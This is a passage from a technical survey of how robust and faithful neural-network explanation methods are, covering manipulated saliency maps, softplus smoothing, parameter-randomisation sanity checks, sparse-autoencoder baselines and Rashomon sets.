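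The much smaller CIFAR-10 images were less fragile than ImageNet images, as the dimension argument predicts. However, the CIFAR-10 test also used a different network and compared the top 100 pixels instead of the top 1,000, so having fewer dimensions may not be the only reason.

### Curvature and softplus smoothing

A search can also aim for a particular explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, paired randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and altered one of each pair until its map resembled the map of the other. A picture of a dog, still classified as before, received the explanation map of a cat. They did this for 100 images per method on the network VGG-16, with six methods:

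- the input gradient
- gradient times input
- Integrated Gradients
- Guided Backpropagation
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which shares the output score among the units of each layer in turn
- Pattern Attribution, which is similar to a gradient but multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. The method also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10. Dombrowski and colleagues penalised differences in the map and the output, and reported how similar the images were afterwards instead of setting a fixed limit such as 8. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with those of Ghorbani and colleagues to judge how fragile each method is.

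Their explanation is based on the level set, the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient without changing the output. For example, the level sets of f(x₁, x₂) = √(x₁² + x₂²) are circles. Moving a quarter of the way round the circle of radius 0.1, from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), covers a distance of 0.157. The output stays at 0.1, but the gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so all the importance moves from the first feature to the second.

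Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on this effect. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and q be nearby inputs on the same level set. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ × (length of the shortest path from p to q within the level set)

where κ is the largest curvature of the level set nearby. A circle of radius 0.1 has a curvature of 10, so the limit for the example is 1.57, and the actual change is 1.41. The curvature of a level set is the Hessian's effect along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. The theorem therefore requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length, since the direction of a tiny gradient can swing almost freely.

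ReLU networks have kinks where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues smooth these with the softplus function:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

For large β, softplus is almost identical to ReLU. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and with β = 100 the slope of softplus rises by almost as much. With β = 1 it rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, and for a whole network κ is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. Reducing β therefore lowers the limit on how far the explanation can move.

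One defence keeps the original network for the prediction and computes the explanation from a copy that uses softplus units with β of about 1. On manipulated images, this restored maps close to the originals for all six explanation methods. Searches for perturbations that change the smoothed explanations were also less successful than searches against the unsmoothed ones. For a single layer, the smoothed gradient provably equals a SmoothGrad explanation averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, with noise whose width is proportional to 1/β. In deeper networks the two explanations only look similar, but softplus smoothing needs one pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

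The searches had already used softplus for a different reason. Finding the direction that changes a gradient fastest requires second derivatives, and those of a ReLU network are zero everywhere except at the kinks. Both teams therefore searched on a softplus copy of the network and then measured the result on the original. For the same reason, the approximation gradient change ≈ Hδ describes a ReLU network only loosely. It predicts no change, but the gradient jumps when a step crosses a kink.

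### Certificates give an upper bound

A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation can change the explanation by more than a stated amount. It gives an upper bound on the worst-case change, while a search gives a lower bound. The softplus method makes certificates possible because it limits the curvature everywhere.

The calculation is easy for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ vₖ softplus(wₖ·x). Each hidden unit adds at most (β/4)|vₖ|‖wₖ‖² to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, whatever the input, so

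gradient change ≤ (β/4) × Σ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖² × ‖δ‖

Suppose there are 100 hidden units with |vₖ| = 0.1 and ‖wₖ‖ = 1. With β = 1, a step of length 0.1 can change the gradient by at most 0.25. If a search finds such a step that changes it by 0.15, the largest possible change lies between 0.15 and 0.25. With β = 100, the upper bound rises to 25, which is probably too loose to be useful. The bound also applies only to the softplus network, because the original ReLU network corresponds to infinite β, which makes the bound infinite.

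Depth makes such certificates much weaker. Dombrowski and colleagues derive a constant for deep networks that contains products of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. If each of 16 layers had a weight matrix with norm 10, a product over all of them would be 10¹⁶. The theorem is a good reason to prefer a small β, but it would seldom give a useful bound for a large classifier.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* gives a theorem of the same kind for its own method. The bound depends on the Lipschitz constants of the model and of its gradient, which the paper calls "generally intractable" for deep networks. It also omits terms that are negligible only for very small perturbations.

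Testers sometimes multiply the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x by the step length to get a quick estimate of the change in the gradient. Kamath and colleagues cite such a result and prove that it still holds after averaging each pixel's score with its neighbours'. The estimate is not a certificate, because curvature can be higher a short distance away. At x = 0, the rippled function has a second derivative of 0, so the estimate is 0, yet the gradient falls from 2 to 0 by x = 0.0314. A certificate has to use the largest curvature anywhere within the limit. That curvature is 100 here, which gives a bound of 3.14, above the true change of 2.

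### Recent searches

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also compared results from sampled and searched perturbations on six ImageNet classifiers, testing its own method, ERIG, against Integrated Gradients and a variant called IDGI. All three methods track how the output changes along a path from a black image to the real one. IDGI divides each change among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. ERIG keeps the shares nearly equal unless some pixels have much larger gradients than others.

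The sampled test drew 50 random perturbations per image, each changing every pixel value by at most 0.1. The search used the same limit, took 100 steps from each of three starting points, and kept the predicted class unchanged. The table shows the proportional change in the whole explanation divided by the proportional change in the whole input.

| Model | Integrated Gradients, sampled | Searched | IDGI, sampled | Searched | ERIG, sampled | Searched |
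| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 117.3 | 18.7 | 65.5 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 77.8 | 1.27 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 2.20 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 58.3 | 4.95 | 4.35 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 65.5 | 13.4 | 65.7 | 1.60 | 4.07 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 77.7 | 13.1 | 62.0 | 0.76 | 1.90 |

The search usually found much larger changes than sampling did. On EfficientNet, sampling underestimated ERIG's sensitivity by a factor of 11. IDGI also appeared more stable than Integrated Gradients under sampling, but less stable under the search.

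In three cases the searched figure is lower than the sampled one, which is impossible for a real worst case over the same perturbations. For Integrated Gradients on EVA-02 and ERIG on ResNet101, the same ratio without the proportional scaling rose, so the fall may come from how the figures combine many images. For ERIG on ViT-Base the unscaled ratio also fell, most likely because the search missed perturbations that random sampling had found.

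ERIG was the most stable method on every model. The paper reports an average advantage of about 90 times over the next-best method, but that average includes measures that depend on the scale of the scores, and ERIG's scores are very small. By the scaled ratio in the table, the advantage ranges from about 4 times on MobileNetV4 to 63 times on ResNet101. Part of this advantage may come from the nearly equal shares, since a map with a large constant component changes little in proportion to its size. However, ERIG is far from a constant explanation, because it did about as well as the best competing methods in tests that removed or restored pixels in order of importance. The searched comparison also omits three methods from the sampled one, including SmoothGrad and Guided Integrated Gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients makes discrete choices, so a gradient-based search has no gradient to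 follow.

Retraining the model is another way to make its explanations more stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) proposes training with a learning rate close to the highest at which training still converges. Earlier work found that such learning rates lead to parameters around which the training loss curves less. The paper argues that, under certain assumptions, the model's output then also curves less as the input changes.

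It trained classifiers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and searched for the largest change in the direction of the input gradient on 500 images per model. The measure is the L2 distance between gradients scaled to length 1, so it runs from 0 to 2. The paper also measured the change under random perturbations. These are the results for the network ResNet-50:

| Training | Accuracy | Searched change | Change under random perturbation |
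| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| High learning rate (the proposed method) | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Smoother units substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

A change of 0.61 corresponds to turning the gradient by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The high learning rate did as well as the gradient penalty, which made training about four times slower. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the high learning rate reduced the change found by the search from 0.11 to 0.07.

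The size of the improvement on ResNet-50 is doubtful, because random perturbations moved the gradient further than the search did in four of the six rows. Measured with random perturbations, the improvement from the high learning rate is much less than sixfold, with the value falling from 0.23 to 0.15. Unless the random perturbations were larger, the search stopped well short of the worst case. It took only ten steps and may also have followed poor directions. The paper explains log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives a ReLU network nonzero second derivatives without softplus. But those derivatives come entirely from the final softmax, so they gave the search no information about the kinks inside the network.

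The last row shows a risk of smoothing, since 10% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues would still take the prediction from the original network, but the explanation from a smoothed copy. If the copy can no longer recognise the images, its stable gradient is a poor guide to why the original made its prediction. A tester who uses smoothing should check the copy's accuracy before trusting its explanations.

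### Whether the method or the model is fragile

Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the maps differ because the network is fragile, not because the explanation methods are broken. A gradient map correctly measures how the output responds to tiny changes at one input, both before and after the perturbation. The circle example supports this view, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both exact. The training results also support it, because the explanation method was the same in every row and only the network changed, although differences between searches may account for part of the variation.

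How much an explanation changes also depends on the explanation method. On the same networks, ERIG changed far less than Integrated Gradients, and Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients harder to change than the plain gradient. But a method can be less sensitive to the network's curvature either because it averages over many inputs or because it hardly distinguishes between features. Attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer weights each part of an image, are an example of the second. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, the high learning rate often failed to make these maps more stable, and sometimes made them less stable. At the lowest learning rates, the attention in every layer had an entropy of 5.3, about the maximum for the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16. Each part of the image got almost the same weight, so the maps had little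 pattern for a perturbation to disrupt.

Kamath and colleagues instead blame the distance measure used to compare explanations. Their results explain why random noise looked so damaging in the early experiments, but not the shift in centre of mass that Ghorbani and colleagues found, or a dog image whose explanation map matches a cat's. Neither of those findings depends on counting one-pixel shifts as misses.

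Kamath and colleagues used LENS, their shift-tolerant measure, to score perturbations designed to reduce ordinary overlap, so the high LENS scores are not worst cases. When they searched for perturbations to reduce LENS directly, the attacks were weaker by both measures. They concluded that attacking LENS may need fundamentally different ideas. A better search might still find much lower LENS scores.

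How stable the map should be depends on its purpose, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued. A doctor who reads the map as the evidence for a diagnosis will expect two indistinguishable scans with the same diagnosis to have the same map. The input gradient was not designed to meet that expectation. If the search finds two such scans with different maps, the doctor has a reason to use a different explanation method, even if every gradient was computed correctly.

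## Randomising the model's parameters

Unlike a search over inputs, the parameter randomisation test keeps the input fixed and changes the model. It replaces the numbers a network has learned with random ones, and the tester compares the explanations before and after. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because a saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. They showed that some popular methods produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

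Unlike a stability test, this test requires the explanation to change, because the trained model it described no longer exists. The constant explanation therefore fails, although it gets a perfect score on every stability measure. Adebayo and colleagues also argue that someone looking for a fault in a model's parameters needs an explanation that depends on those parameters.

### How the test works

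The cascading version starts at the output layer and works down:

1. Compute the explanation of one class score for the trained model.
2. Replace the parameters of the output layer with random numbers and leave the other layers alone.
3. Compute the explanation again for the same input and class, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well and repeat step 3, until every layer is random.

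Let θ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the parameters when the top k of L layers are random. The test gives a curve:

similarity(Φ(x; θ), Φ(x; θ⁽ᵏ⁾)) for k = 1, 2, …, L

The one-layer version randomises a single layer, measures the similarity, and restores that layer before moving to the next. It shows which layers the explanation depends on, while the cascade shows how much of the explanation remains as more layers are randomised.

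Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They drew the new parameters from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

They used four similarity measures: Spearman correlation of the signed scores, Spearman correlation of the absolute scores, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each small block of a map. To find the similarity expected by chance, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise. Each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

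### Which methods failed

The input gradient and GradCAM passed. GradCAM makes a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer by weighting each of its feature maps by an average gradient. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed on every network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the GradCAM map. Their maps hardly changed even when all the network's weights were randomised. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its Guided Backpropagation map looked almost identical to that of a network with random weights.

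Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input appeared sensitive to randomisation depended on the measure. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks had been randomised, and the absolute rank correlation and SSIM stayed well above zero. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying by the input can cause this pattern. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with value 0, and the rest are equally bright. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0 in any model. If the gradients before and after randomisation are unrelated, the signed rank correlation is about 0. But the absolute rank correlation is about 0.98, because both maps rank all the black pixels below all the bright ones.

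That agreement is not a fault in Integrated Gradients. With an all-black baseline input, a black pixel is already at its baseline value, so it should get a score of 0 whatever the model has learned. In a related 2018 reply, Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test when the tester keeps the signs of the scores.

A network's architecture can also make edges appear in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern of active ReLUs changes at an edge, which changes the gradient, so even a random filter can produce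 an outline of the object.

Adebayo and colleagues added a second test that randomises the training labels instead of the parameters. They shuffled the labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but still highlighted plausible parts of the digits, even though the network had learned nothing about digits that generalised to new images.

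### Measuring the output as well

An unchanged explanation is suspicious only if the model has changed, so a tester should measure the output change at every step. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026), a study of vision transformers, reports changes in both the output and the explanation. Its model divides a photograph into parts, such as a bird's wing or tail, and processes each one separately. It then compares the parts, and pairs of parts, with learned prototypes for every class. The class score is an exact sum of these comparisons, and the terms of the sum are the explanation.

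Tomczyk and colleagues first randomised the prototypes, and then also the last few layers they had trained. They measured the rank correlation between the new and original explanations on 200 photographs of birds (the CUB dataset) and 200 of aircraft.

| Model | Rank correlation, birds | Accuracy, birds | Rank correlation, aircraft | Accuracy, aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 1.00 | 92.0% | 1.00 | 91.6% |
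| Random prototypes | 0.00 | 1.5% | 0.00 | 1.5% |
| Random prototypes and last layers | −0.05 | 1.5% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The 1.00 in the first row is the correlation of an explanation with itself. The accuracy figures show that randomising the prototypes left the classifier almost useless, with only 1.5% of birds identified correctly, or three in 200. Without these figures, a correlation of zero could also mean that the explanation changes completely after any change to the parameters, even one that leaves the predictions intact.

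The fall in correlation was almost inevitable, because the explanation consists of comparisons with prototypes and the prototypes were now random. It confirms that the software works as designed, but it provides little evidence about whether people should prefer this explanation to another. Accuracy is also an average over images, so to interpret one explanation, a tester must measure how much the output changed for that input.

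Randomising a layer sometimes hardly changes the model's output. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomised single layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections that carry activations past each group of layers. The model's scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with its original scores. When they randomised one layer near the top, the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation also stayed largely the same. The random layer's contribution to the map changed a great deal, but most of the map came through the skip connection. A tester who looked only at the maps would have concluded that the explanation method failed the test, although the maps correctly reflected how little the output had changed.

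### Noise can look like sensitivity

Binder and colleagues tried to explain why Guided Backpropagation does badly in the randomisation test but well in another test, in which they blurred the image patches that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell. In the blurring test, on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

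They traced part of the contradiction to SSIM, which rewards noise in this test. Their theorem concerns matching patches of two maps, a and b. Hold the patches' means fixed and suppose their covariance σ_ab is not negative. Then the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and that smallest value is at most

c₂ / (σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)

The proof takes the two factors of SSIM in turn, with the variances fixed as well. The covariance appears only in the factor (2σ_ab + c₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂), which increases with the covariance. Its minimum is therefore at σ_ab = 0, where it equals the bound. The other factor contains only the means, and its absolute value is at most 1 because 2|μ_a μ_b| never exceeds μ_a² + μ_b².

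For maps with values from 0 to 1, c₂ is usually 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.04, the bound is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. Two unrelated patches of noise therefore get an almost perfect result in a test where low similarity counts as good.

Noise can also hide a map's failure to depend on the parameters. Suppose a map consists of an outline of the object, which does not depend on the parameters, plus pixel noise that changes completely whenever they do. If the noise has nine times the variance of the outline, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation is about 0.1 (taking the means as zero and the constants as negligible), whereas the outline alone would score 1.

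Binder and colleagues note that the gradients of ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel in a way that resembles noise, which may be why gradient methods do so well. Repeated runs cannot reveal this noise, because the same input and parameters always give the same gradient. Changing the measure is not a simple fix, because Binder and colleagues proved similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between rescaled maps.

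Smooth maps, by contrast, can keep high similarity scores even when randomisation changes them substantially. In the original Inception experiment, GradCAM's SSIM stayed about as high as that of Guided Backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues passed GradCAM and failed Guided Backpropagation. Angelakis's smooth maps for medical images also kept a high cosine similarity after their rankings had changed almost completely.

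The theorem shows that low similarity is weak evidence in favour of a method, but high similarity still counts against it. This is a problem for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps look the same when the whole network is random. Its success in the blurring test only partly offsets this, because blurring changes a patch most where there are edges and fine texture. A method that only marked edges might also do well, and including an edge detector in the comparison would show how well.

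### What random upper layers leave in place

The second criticism from Binder and colleagues concerns the order of the cascade. When only the upper layers are random, the model is g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not depend on a region of the image, then neither does g(φ(x)), for any g. A faithful explanation must give that region a low score both before and after randomisation, so the two maps must be similar there.

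They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the first 12 layers and randomising the rest. In a photograph of a person holding a fish, the lake's surface stayed irrelevant and the fish's outline stayed prominent with every set of random weights.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of positive activations, and every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in the other. Now give all of them new random weights with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

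½ − arctan(K)/π

For K = 10 this is about 3%, so the regions that activate the lower layers most will usually dominate the explanation, regardless of the random layers above them.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. A method whose explanations change more may be noisier, or may fail to reflect what the model retains after randomisation. They do not dispute that an explanation should change when parameter changes alter the model's behaviour.

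The argument about intact lower layers applies to most of the cascade, but not to its last step, where no learned layer remains. Guided Backpropagation failed at that step too. A tester can avoid the problem of intact lower layers by randomising the whole network at once, or by starting from the bottom so that the random layers disrupt everything above them.

### The result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. As Binder and colleagues summarise it, some methods appear to fail because of the task the tester chose, not because they ignore the parameters. This can happen with the black pixels described above. When a white digit sits on a black background, gradient times input confines its scores to the digit in any model, so the absolute scores look similar before and after randomisation. The scores could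 change more on an image with few dark pixels.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Integrated Gradients on an Inception image classifier and on the language model BERT, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They randomised each network from the top down, with ten random draws at each step, and tested the method with and without its final multiplication by x − b, the difference between the input and the baseline input.

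On images, the full method's maps kept the visible structure of the photograph. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step on, and SSIM was about half as high. On text, the explanations from both versions changed completely, with a median cosine similarity near zero.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the difference by how Integrated Gradients scores a word. BERT represents each word by an embedding, which has no visible structure. Integrated Gradients scores each number in the embedding, and the tester adds these scores to get one per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which removes most of the pattern that the multiplication would otherwise carry over.

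Part of the contrast arises because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used Spearman correlation for both, the median was near zero for each, with or without the multiplication. People can see real structure in the image maps, but the numbers do not show that Integrated Gradients depends less on the parameters of image models than on those of text models. They recommend comparing explanations with and without the multiplication to see how much of the map comes from the input.

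### A smoothed test and an entropy test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, answered the criticisms with two new versions of the test. The smoothed version averages the explanations of N noisy copies of the input before comparing them:

similarity( (1/N) Σ Φ(x + ηᵢ; θ), (1/N) Σ Φ(x + ηᵢ; θ') )

Here ηᵢ is Gaussian noise added to the input. Both averages use the same copies, and the random layers start at the bottom of the network.

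In the earlier example of a fixed outline hidden under noise, SSIM was 0.1. If the noise in the map is independent for each copy, averaging 50 copies cuts the noise variance from 9 times the outline's variance to 0.18 times. SSIM then rises to 1/1.18, or about 0.85, which shows that the outline is unchanged.

On ImageNet classifiers, smoothing strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods but barely changed that of Guided Backpropagation and similar methods. The direction of this effect agrees with the theorem, but the largest gap between any two methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for little of that gap, or smoothing with 50 copies does not remove enough of the noise.

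The smoothed test also examines a different explanation from the one a user sees. A smoothed test of the gradient, for example, is an ordinary test of SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the explanation method, and that removing it before the test may give unrepresentative results.

Their second test avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures whether the explanation becomes more complex when the whole network is random:

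rise in complexity = (ξ(Φ(x; θ')) − ξ(Φ(x; θ))) / ξ(Φ(x; θ))

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. If 90% of a map's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomisation then spreads the scores evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.386, a relative increase of 3.26, or 326%. The entropy of an already noisy explanation has little room to rise, so noise no longer helps it on the test.

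Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten methods and a random attribution, using two ImageNet networks and a small network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method ranked best in every setting. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original finding. The random attribution ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked even lower.

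The entropy test can miss changes in which pixels are important, because a histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are. If randomisation moved all the high scores to the other side of the image, the entropy would not rise. A correct explanation can fail the test for the same reason. Shuffling the weights of a linear model changes which features matter, and the gradient changes to match exactly, but the entropy of the scores stays the same.

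To compare the tests, Hedström and colleagues scored each one from 0 to 1 on whether it gave consistent results after slight disturbances and different results after severe ones. Averaged over 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, the original test scored 0.61, the smoothed test 0.62 and the entropy test 0.65. These gains are modest, and many individual differences were within the measured variation.

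The explanations from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree, so by their account every method passed the pass-or-fail version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend. A pass-or-fail test is therefore of little use without a threshold, and choosing one raises the same questions about measures, noise and tasks.

### Sparse autoencoders and random language models

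A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary entry, called a latent, as a possible concept and describe it by looking at the text that activates it.

A language model can write and grade these descriptions. It reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description, and a second run uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of the predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the model under study having learned anything.

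They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
- a model with every parameter randomised, matching the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix;
- the same, but keeping the learned token embeddings;
- a control that kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

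Heap and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each version and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random versions largely overlapped, and only the control scored near chance. The scores separated trained from random versions better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which the scores also distinguished trained models from random ones.

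The latents in the random models were different, usually responding to one token or a few. For example, one latent in an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers". Even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so an autoencoder can pick out a single word, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe correctly.

Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent. A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained model and was generally lower in the random models. Only the trained model had latents that activated on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

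This differs from the failure of Guided Backpropagation, whose explanations stayed the same when the model changed. Here the autoencoders found different latents, but their scores were similar. The fault is in the measuring procedure, so the result does not show that autoencoders miss what a trained model has learned.

### Randomising the explainer

A tester can also keep the trained model and randomise the explainer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this with the two halves of an autoencoder. The encoder decides how active each latent is, and the decoder holds the latents' directions. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder at random directions and trained the rest. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In the third, they fixed the encoder at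 random values.

The experiments used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Besides automated interpretability, they included two tests of usefulness. Probing finds the single latent that best detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

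Korznikov and colleagues compare the best baseline on each test with a fully trained autoencoder. The baselines score 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. They conclude that these tests cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure, as the results for one common design show. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

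| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each measure had 30 comparisons between trained and baseline autoencoders across the models and layers tested. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. In a later layer, it scored about the same as the baselines on causal editing (0.51, against 0.49 to 0.51).

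These baselines are also only partly random, because each still trains part of the autoencoder. The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so a good score with a random decoder may reflect what the encoder learned. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the encoder fixed instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

The decoder that stays near its random start can also learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any restricted direction being able to reach a given feature is practically zero. That practically rules out a perfect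 match, but a latent strongly aligned with a feature may still do well in these tests.

Their experiment with artificial data avoids this problem because the correct answer is known. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features, at least when the features are independent of one another, as they were here.

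Similar results before and after randomisation have a different meaning in each of these experiments:

| Experiment | Model | Explainer | What similar results suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Randomised | Same procedure | The explanation may not depend on the parameters |
| Heap and colleagues | Randomised | Retrained for each model | The score does not detect what the model learned |
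| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Partly randomised | The score does not detect what the explainer learned |

### Wrong explanations that pass

An explanation that passes the parameter randomisation test depends on the model's parameters, but it may still be wrong. For example, reversing the sign of every score in a gradient explanation turns evidence for a class into evidence against it. The reversed explanation gets exactly the same test result as the correct one, because the test compares the explanations from before and after randomisation, and reversing both leaves their similarity unchanged.

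An explanation can even pass the original test without containing any information about the model's behaviour. Suppose Φ seeds a random-number generator with the model's parameters and returns the output as a map. Changing a single weight then gives an unrelated map. Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of independent Gaussian noise maps using four similarity measures, which averaged within 0.002 of zero. This explanation would therefore pass with an almost perfect result.

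Like the constant explanation, seeded noise would get a perfect score in the stability tests, because the seed does not depend on the input. The smoothed randomisation test would not detect it, because averaging 50 identical maps does not reduce the noise. The entropy test would detect it, since noise is about as complex before randomisation as after, but that test also fails the correct gradient of a linear model with shuffled weights. To distinguish seeded noise from a correct explanation, a tester has to change the input and check whether the explanation's scores predict the change in output.

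## Comparing explanations across models that predict equally well

Randomising a model's parameters ruins its predictions, but milder changes barely affect them. A developer can retrain the model with a new random seed, change a hyperparameter (a training setting, such as the strength of a penalty), or round the weights to save memory. If the explanations then differ while the accuracy stays the same, the explanation method may be unreliable, or both explanations may be correct, because equally accurate models can compute different functions.

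Suppose two thermometers agree in every record of the training and test data. Model A returns the first reading, x₁, and model B returns the second, x₂. Their outputs are identical on all the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gradients are exact, and the models' outputs would differ if one thermometer failed.

### Equal accuracy and equal functions

A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform almost equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best observed loss.

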